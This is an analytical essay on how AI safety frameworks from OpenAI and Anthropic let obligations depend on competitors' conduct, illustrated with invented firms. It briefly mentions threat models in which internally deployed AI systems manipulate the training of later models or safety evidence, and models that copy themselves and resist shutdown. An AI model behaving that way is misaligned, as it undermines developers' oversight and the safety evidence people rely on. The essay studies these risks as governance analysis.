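# Competitor-conduct clauses in AI safety frameworks at the research automation threshold

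## What safety frameworks promise and where competitors come in

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI names the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model and the safeguards it says it will have in place once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Some developers have also written provisions that make their obligations depend partly on how careful their rivals are. Such a provision could let a developer go ahead with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require of itself. Developers may soon have reason to use these provisions, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, and a developer that pauses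 while this is happening risks falling behind rivals that do not.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that makes the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

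These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built rules on them. Anthropic (2026) still called its framework voluntary when it updated its policy page on December 2, and listed Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the current text. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Companies also revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

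### The if-then structure

A framework is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. To write one, the developer first identifies a threat, meaning a way a model could cause a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic, and chooses tests for that ability and the safeguards the threshold requires. The developer runs the tests on each new model. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are in place, the developer delays its release and, for the most dangerous abilities, its further development.

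Larch, an invented company, worries about attacks on electricity grids. Under its framework, a model crosses the threshold if it can take over at least three of ten replica control rooms without human help. Larch promises two safeguards for such a model: filters that stop customers from using it for attacks, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Larch's newest model takes over four of the ten control rooms. The filters work, but the security team needs another ten weeks. The framework requires Larch to keep the model off the market for those ten weeks, even if its sales staff object.

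OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development if a model is Critical, meaning it could open an unprecedented path to severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would be enough at the Critical level, so it wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had.

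OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so a test score alone does not settle it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers may comment, but the company that hopes to release the model sets the threshold, arranges the tests and judges the result.

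Anthropic has also changed the "then" half of the promise. Its framework, rewritten in February 2026, separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what others do from stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

Safeguards also matter during internal deployment, when a company uses its own model before a public release or without one. Such a model may write code, run experiments and help train its successors, and outsiders may not know it exists. Anthropic worries that AI systems in this position could manipulate the training of later models, or the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. Both OpenAI and Anthropic extend their frameworks to internal deployment. OpenAI includes significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) even when it deploys them only internally. Anthropic commits to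 reporting on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered, including, at a minimum, any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The danger from AI that automates AI research would probably begin with internal deployment, since a developer can put such a model to work without any customers.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can judge the danger of its models by absolute risk or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the chance of catastrophe from the developer's own systems once its safeguards are in place, whatever anyone else does. Anthropic describes it as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Marginal risk is the risk the developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose, so it depends on competitors.

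Suppose Larch's model, with all its safeguards working, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone black out a region. That is its absolute risk. A rival then starts selling an equally able model with no filters. Larch estimates that in nine out of ten cases where its own model helped cause a blackout, the attacker would have managed just as well with the rival's. On that estimate, Larch's marginal risk, which excludes those cases, is 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a tenth of the earlier figure, although Larch's model is just as dangerous as before and the region is in more danger. The new figure also depends on Larch's own guess about how attackers would behave.

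Anthropic accepts that absolute and marginal risk can diverge. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it also promises to publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections and how the comparison affected its reasoning. When a developer counts marginal risk, its own safety decision depends partly on how careless its competitors are. It would not need the comparison if it held itself to a fixed level of absolute risk.

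### Four kinds of competitor-conduct clause

A competitor-conduct clause makes a developer's obligations depend on what its rivals do. Some of these clauses are meant to strengthen protection rather than weaken it.

A loosening clause lets a developer lower its requirements if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI's framework has included one, with conditions, since 2025. If Larch had a loosening clause without conditions, it could cite the rival's unfiltered model and release its own in week three, with seven weeks of security work still to do.

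A conditional delay commitment is a promise to delay development or deployment only if rivals are behind or are comparably safe. Anthropic adopted commitments of this type in its 2026 rewrite. One of them applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such a commitment can leave a developer about as free as a loosening clause would. Williams and Freund say the difference is the starting point. Under its earlier policy, they write, Anthropic started with a high level of safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar ones; under the new policy it starts with a lower level and raises it only if others do or if it has a clear lead. A developer that uses a loosening clause has to claim an exception in public, while one whose conditional delay commitment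 does not apply needs no exception because it never promised to wait. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this is a statement of intent that leaves the decision with the company.

A competitor's conduct can also be a reason to strengthen protections. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and if it can match them at comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top", Anthropic's name for raising standards across the industry by example and by competition for staff and customers.

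A developer can go further and promise to help a rival, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles separate from its safety framework. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

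Under this pledge, OpenAI would have a reason to stop competing if a rival were careful, but it could not use a rival's carelessness to justify relaxing its own precautions. The pledge's weakness is that outsiders cannot tell when it takes effect, because the Charter does not say who would decide whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to success.

It is doubtful that the pledge still binds OpenAI in practice. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, with the wording intact. But two months earlier, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), had listed five new principles (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) and left the pledge out. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of OpenAI's readiness to step aside. The closest the new text comes to the pledge is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at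 times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding further. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles. By November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were presenting commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, while also proposing shared safety standards.

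In April, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he neither repeated nor withdrew the pledge. The pledge is still published, but it seems sensible not to count on OpenAI acting on it.

### The question for safety-motivated labs

Competitor-conduct clauses are most awkward for a safety-motivated lab, a company that builds the most capable AI and says a main reason is to reduce the risks of AI. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of the technology depend heavily on its developers' choices, so how they build it matters as well as whether they do. On this view, a careful company at the front can make everyone safer.

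In November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached the research automation threshold in its safety framework, the level at which AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research and development. It based this finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to its November 10 filing to US securities regulators, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

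A lab invokes a competitor-conduct clause when it proceeds with less protection than its framework would otherwise require or recommend, and gives its rivals' conduct as a reason. Suppose a safety-motivated lab does this just as AI starts to automate AI research. A critic could say the lab has given up its reason for existing, since it asked for trust by promising to behave better than the rivals it now cites. The lab could answer that it is doing what its founders set it up to do. Anthropic already reasons this way in its policy, where it argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Does invoking the clause refute the case for safety-motivated labs, or does it follow from that case?

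## OpenAI's 2025 provision on rivals without comparable safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a three-sentence clause on competitors under the heading "Marginal risk". If another company builds or releases a dangerous model without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has promised for such a model, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on four conditions. OpenAI also summarized the clause in a public announcement, but the summary differs from the framework in ways that affect when OpenAI could use the clause and how far it could lower its requirements.

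### The clause and the announcement

The clause covers a rival that might "develop or release a system with High or Critical capability" without "comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". OpenAI has set High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It studies some other dangers, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, but has not set thresholds for them, so the clause would not cover a rival's carelessness about those.

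Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has acted in this way. It must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share evidence that they are. OpenAI says it will stay more protective to avoid a race to the bottom.

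If OpenAI meets all four conditions, it may adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area". A rival's lack of protection against hackers would therefore not justify relaxing OpenAI's safeguards on biology. But biology and chemistry share a category, so OpenAI could perhaps cite a rival's failure to guard against chemical weapons when relaxing its biological safeguards.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on the same day and gives a shorter version.

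| Point | Framework | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a system | Releases a system |
| The rival's system | High or Critical capability in one of the three areas | "High-risk" |
| What OpenAI has to confirm | That the rival has done this | That the risk landscape has changed |
| What OpenAI may adjust | Safeguards in the same capability area | Its requirements |
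| More protective than whom | The other developer | Not stated |
| Information to validate the claim | OpenAI will share it | Not mentioned |

Under the framework, OpenAI compares itself only with the rival whose conduct it cites, and that rival may be the least careful company in the field. Someone who read only the announcement could think that OpenAI would stay more protective than the industry in general.

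The framework's clause also applies more broadly, since a rival only has to develop a model, not release it. This matters most for AI self-improvement, because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. However, OpenAI would struggle to confirm what a rival was doing in private. The framework's wording is inconsistent, since the change log at the end describes the clause as a response to another actor that "releases" such a system. The broader wording probably governs, because the framework is the policy and the announcement only summarizes it.

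The announcement requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, which is stricter than the framework's requirement to confirm that a rival has released a model without comparable safeguards. Such a release might barely change the risk landscape if hardly anyone used the model, or if it were no more dangerous than models already on sale.

It is unclear how the clause works at the Critical level. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework partly supports this, since the clause mentions Critical capability. But in April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical safeguards to lower, only its promise to halt development until it had specified some. If a halt counts as a level of safeguards, OpenAI could lift it in response to a rival without comparable safeguards. Otherwise,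 the clause had no effect at the Critical level until OpenAI specified the safeguards it would require.

### An invented rival with no biological filters

Suppose that Sorrel, an invented company, starts selling a chatbot that will answer any question about pathogens. OpenAI has a model with High biological capability. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors conversations, and checks scientists' identities before giving them fuller access. OpenAI is losing customers because of the identity checks and would like to drop them.

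OpenAI would first have to show that Sorrel's chatbot has High capability. The chatbot meets that threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI could buy access and run its own tests. Since the chatbot refuses nothing, the results should fairly indicate what an attacker could get from it.

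Sorrel's safeguards would be harder to assess. OpenAI could see that the chatbot never refuses, but it might not see whether Sorrel employs people to review suspicious conversations and ban the customers involved. OpenAI's own framework allows a developer to show that a model is safe enough through refusals, monitoring, restricted access or a combination of them, so a company with good monitoring and no refusals may still be protected. OpenAI has not defined "comparable", nor has it said what evidence would count as rigorous confirmation or whether anyone outside the company would check it.

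OpenAI would then have to judge whether dropping the identity checks would meaningfully increase the overall risk. It could argue that any attacker it turned away would use Sorrel's chatbot instead. This argument holds only if Sorrel's chatbot is about as useful to an attacker as OpenAI's model. Two models can both have High capability while one is much better than the other. If OpenAI's model is better, some attackers who would fail with Sorrel's might succeed with OpenAI's.

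OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase. An extra 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people comes to five expected deaths a year, and it is hard to tell from the framework whether OpenAI would count that as meaningful. OpenAI could also lower its safeguards in small steps, such as dropping the identity checks one year and cutting back its monitoring the next, and judge each change too small to matter even if the two together did matter.

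The public acknowledgement could be a sentence in a blog post. OpenAI would have to disclose that it was adjusting its safeguards, but the clause does not require it to name Sorrel, list the safeguards it was dropping or publish its risk assessment. The framework also sets no deadline. OpenAI would have to share information to support its claim to be more protective than Sorrel, which would be hard to do without describing both companies' safeguards. But it has not said who would receive the information, so it might give the details to a government agency and publish very little.

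OpenAI could easily stay more protective than Sorrel, because Sorrel has no filters. It could drop the identity checks and much of its monitoring and still meet the condition. The condition therefore constrains OpenAI least when the rival is most reckless, which is also when OpenAI would have the best case for using the clause. OpenAI might not know how to apply the condition to a more careful rival. If Sorrel's chatbot refused nothing but Sorrel guarded its model weights better than OpenAI did, OpenAI would have to decide whose safeguards were more protective overall, and it has published no scale for comparing them.

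Suppose Sorrel adds strong filters six months later. OpenAI has set no time limit on an adjustment and has not promised to reverse one if the rival improves. It has promised to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which reads like a continuing duty. OpenAI would then have to strengthen its safeguards if Sorrel's became more protective, but only enough to exceed them again. If Sorrel's improved but remained slightly less protective, OpenAI could leave the identity checks off. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, and it could restore the checks then.

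### Weighing rivals without using the clause

OpenAI can also take rivals into account in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence of those models' safeguards.

The clause's four conditions do not apply to this judgment. In the invented case, the group could decide that OpenAI's model was safe enough without identity checks because Sorrel's chatbot was on sale. OpenAI would then have met its normal standard and made no adjustment, so it would have nothing to acknowledge.

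OpenAI provides a partial check on this by promising to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, although it may redact or summarize them. If a rival's conduct decided the matter, the published reasons ought to include it. But if OpenAI published reasons that didn't mention rivals, an outsider could not tell whether the group had ignored rivals' conduct or given it some weight.

If a wide range of safeguards would meet OpenAI's normal standard, OpenAI can remove quite a few of them before it has to declare an exception, so it needs the clause less. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary, Zach Stein-Perlman called the standard for High models "super vague". Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's ideas for preventing misuse were reasonable but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

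### Who would decide

OpenAI lists in the clause what "we" must confirm and assess, but does not assign these tasks to anyone in particular. Under its general procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would probably handle them and make a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee would then decide.

The group is not independent of the person it advises, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and members to one-year, renewable terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". When the group asks for more protection, its requests are meant to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

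The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but under the procedure only the board itself can overrule the chief executive. The clause does not require OpenAI to get the board's approval before making an adjustment, so a chief executive could use it against the group's advice unless the board stepped in. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and can report suspected violations of the framework.

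Coggins et al. (2025) reached a broader conclusion, stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined what the framework permits rather than what OpenAI claims about it. Their conclusion seems right as a reading of the text, because the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards are in place. It does not show that OpenAI will skip safeguards in practice.

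It is also uncertain who would do the technical work of assessing a rival's model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains, according to Constantin's article *OpenAI preparedness team* (The Next Web, 2026).

### The reception in April 2025

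Critics responded within a day. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the provision was a warning sign of a race to the bottom, and that the company was signaling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Tegmark was speaking about AI companies in general and did not discuss the clause's conditions. Goldman and Kahn also omitted the conditions, quoting the announcement's statement that OpenAI may adjust its requirements but not the next sentence, which lists them.

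Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler was criticizing OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), not for the clause on rivals, and was happy overall to see the framework updated. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about companies changing their standards just as their systems approached a particular danger. Bogen did not single out the clause, but the worry fits it well, since OpenAI could use the clause only once someone had built a dangerous model.

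OpenAI responds to the charge of a race to the bottom by promising to stay more protective than the rival it cites. This promise has some value, because if every developer adopted the same clause and obeyed it, none could lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful company. But they could all lower them to just above that level, so the company with the worst safeguards would set the standard for everyone else.

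The clause has a reasonable justification. If OpenAI had no permitted way to relax its framework while a rival sold an unprotected model, it might abandon the framework quietly. With a public adjustment, outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI's safeguards had changed and that it considered a rival reckless. A company tempted to drop its own safeguards would also have less to gain if it expected OpenAI to follow. These benefits depend on OpenAI announcing the adjustment instead of treating the rival's model as part of the baseline risk, and on some agreement about who is being reckless. Two companies with different kinds of safeguards could each decide that the other's were inadequate and lower their own.

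### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI was applying the 2025 thresholds in August 2026, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way.

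Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the old version. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the source of that threshold. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra crossed the threshold before OpenAI had made the update. OpenAI gave a further account of its safeguards on November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

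OpenAI also does not appear to have announced any adjustment. Astra is the best test so far, because OpenAI's requirements are most demanding at the Critical level, where a company under competitive pressure would have the most reason to escape them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then justified the release in a post on the ordinary ground that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither that post nor *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published when it released the model on September 3, cites any rival's conduct as a reason.

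At a briefing in August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios. Pachocki was explaining why OpenAI was tightening its safeguards, which is close to the opposite of invoking the clause.

The clause requires a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI has not made one, which is fairly good evidence that it has not used the clause. This is weaker evidence that rivals did not influence the decision to release Astra, because the Safety Advisory Group was allowed to count rivals' models as baseline risk. Neither September post shows whether it did.

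## Anthropic's provisions on competitors from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its position on rivals twice, whereas OpenAI has kept the loosening clause it added to its framework in 2025. In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In 2024, it added a loosening clause in a footnote. In February 2026, it removed both the footnote and the promise to pause that the footnote could have softened.

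### The emergency exception of 2023

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Higher levels required tighter security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet put the matching protections in place. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

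Anthropic judged a model's level by the danger it added to a baseline, such as what an attacker could learn from search engines and textbooks. The baseline could change. For example, a model that repeated dangerous information might need fewer protections if that information became widely available. But Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Under this rule, Anthropic could not have lowered its requirements by pointing to Sorrel, the invented company whose chatbot answers any question about pathogens.

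Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe soon unless stopped. If AI could help with the defense, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with poor filters would fall far short of this threshold.

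METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested a broader exception. It had developed the idea of these policies with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that METR worried careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. Under METR's suggestion, a developer could keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

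### The 2024 footnote

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with one much closer to METR's, in a footnote to Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, and wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

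The exception no longer required an imminent catastrophe or consultation with governments, and an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. Anthropic also had to make a milder admission than METR had proposed, since a company can acknowledge that the overall risk from AI is high without saying that its own work is no longer safe.

Anthropic wrote its footnote six months before OpenAI wrote its clause, and gave itself more discretion. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic required neither of itself, and it could act before the rival had crossed the threshold. OpenAI must also judge that its change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, whereas Anthropic seems to have assumed that its own change would not. That assumption might be wrong. If Sorrel's chatbot had barely crossed the threshold and Anthropic's model were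 far more capable, lowering the safeguards on Anthropic's model could add a great deal of risk.

Anthropic's footnote was more demanding than OpenAI's clause in two respects. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to lobby for regulation, and its chief executive could use the clause without the board's approval. Anthropic attached its footnote to the rule on changing the policy, which requires the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. A decision to lower the safeguards would probably have gone through the same process.

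Few readers would have noticed the footnote, which is on the twelfth page of the main text, while the opening sentence still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic listed eleven notable changes in the change log for Version 2.0 but did not include the footnote. It also left the footnote out of the logs for the two small revisions of 2025.

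Anthropic does not appear to have used the footnote. In May 2025 it instead activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and has no loosening clause. Anthropic has less need for one because it now promises less. The policy recommends its strongest safeguards to the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

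The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for developers depends on the threshold. For chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet its own recommendations continuously. It makes no such forecast for the research automation threshold. There, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make outsiders, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; that malicious insiders will get no significant help from the model, even if they include the chief executive; and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Making that argument would probably require Level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organization. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection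 against theft by state-level adversaries.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is more modest. The company will fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development and search them for problems, test its models' behavior systematically, improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish the results with at least one outside review. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

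The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the point where a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Once a model reached it, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but that reaching it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished both the threshold and the requirement.

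There is some evidence that Anthropic didn't change the rule just to escape it, although the timing looks convenient. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. Anthropic had also promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. The bigger loss is at higher levels of capability, where Anthropic had been expected to pause if its protections fell short.

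### Appendix A

Some of the recommendations can still bind Anthropic, depending on its competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets out three scenarios in Appendix A, with the same wording as in February. The two that can require a delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, Anthropic's term for one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, so Appendix A requires no delay for a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The 2024 footnote, by contrast, covered every capability threshold.

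Anthropic revised the research automation threshold in April and again in July, so these commitments may now take effect at a different point even though their wording has not changed.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

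Under this commitment, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, and it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes it has one. Delaying also shrinks the lead. If Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs a year to secure its model, the commitment could lapse with three months of work left.

**Competitors with strong safety measures.** This case applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can assess that protection, and will delay if it cannot yet do so.

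The word "all" makes this scenario hard to reach, because one careless competitor rules it out, as does a lack of strong evidence about any one of them. Suppose four competitors are all careful, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. The chance of getting strong evidence about all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. So in about 59 percent of cases, Anthropic would have no duty to delay even though every competitor was careful.

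**General upleveling** is the promise to try to match a competitor's better protections when the cost is comparable. The promise applies even if only one competitor has better protections, and the model need not be highly capable. If Larch, the invented company concerned about electricity grids, found a cheap way to catch employees copying model weights, Anthropic would have to try to match it. Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay anything while it tries.

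Only the first two scenarios can delay a model. They depend on whether Anthropic has a clear lead and whether its competitors are safe.

| | Competitors have strong safety measures | A competitor lacks them, or the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | The same |
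| Anthropic has no clear lead | Delay until its protections match or exceed theirs | No delay required |

The bottom right cell contains no commitment, so Appendix A does not oblige Anthropic to wait when competitors are close and at least one is unsafe. The same applies if Anthropic cannot tell how close or how safe its competitors are. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies, and promises to use its best judgment in such cases.

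Suppose that in January Anthropic has a highly capable model whose security falls short of its recommendations, and that Larch and Sorrel are clearly more than a year behind. Anthropic has to hold the model back. In April it learns that both companies will have highly capable models by June. Anthropic no longer has the lead, so the first of its two duties to delay ends. Larch can make a strong argument for safety, but Sorrel still has no filters, so the second duty does not begin. Anthropic may go ahead, although its model is as dangerous as it was in January. If Sorrel then built strong protections, Anthropic would have to stop until its own protections were at least as good as those of both companies.

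Anthropic does not promise to go ahead in such a case. In version 3.4, it adds that Appendix A does not prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even then. Anthropic added this sentence in April, after readers pointed out that the language of the February text could be clearer, and described it as clarifying a freedom it already had. Anthropic does not say what would persuade it to pause, or who would have to consider pausing.

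Karnofsky expected little from these commitments. In a passage that appears to concern Appendix A, Karnofsky wrote that the text signals intentions but does not robustly solve a coordination problem, and that both its benefits and its drawbacks are "pretty low". Karnofsky rejected a stricter rule that would require Anthropic to pause unless it had positive evidence that its competitors were taking a given precaution. A developer knows so little about its competitors' protections, and even about what their internal models can do, that such a rule could bind it to a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. The commitments might still do some good if companies publish strong evidence of their own safety, because each company would then find it harder to claim that it had no careful competitors to match.

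### Approval when marginal risk matters

Anthropic has procedures for going ahead partly because of what its rivals are doing. These procedures are part of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to set out the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. When Anthropic determines that absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must give the public more than a comparison with its competitors.

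Anthropic must also describe any benefits of keeping its models or pushing capabilities further, including benefits to its safety research and its influence on policy. It must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its general promise to admit significant absolute risk from its own models also applies.

In 2024, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in lobbying if it lowered its safeguards. It now promises instead to describe the advocacy it has done. The new promise covers more kinds of advocacy, including public warnings and talks with other developers, but Anthropic could keep it by truthfully reporting that it had done very little.

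The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Williams and Freund describe this approval as necessary whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under the policy's text, a minor role requires only the disclosures.

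Anthropic does not define "major role." The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy, and so could help decide whether a report needs anyone else's approval. It is also unclear whether approval must come before the model is used. Anthropic can deploy a model internally between Risk Reports, in which case the next report explains how the company made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Approval several months later would be of limited use for a model that is speeding up research inside the company.

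Anthropic can also avoid the extra steps by justifying a model on other grounds. Anthropic must explain in every Risk Report whether its models' benefits justify their risks. If it concluded that a dangerous model's benefits to medical research justified its absolute risk, it would not be relying on marginal risk, so the disclosure and approval requirements would not apply. OpenAI can similarly avoid its own clause by counting rivals' models as part of the baseline when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

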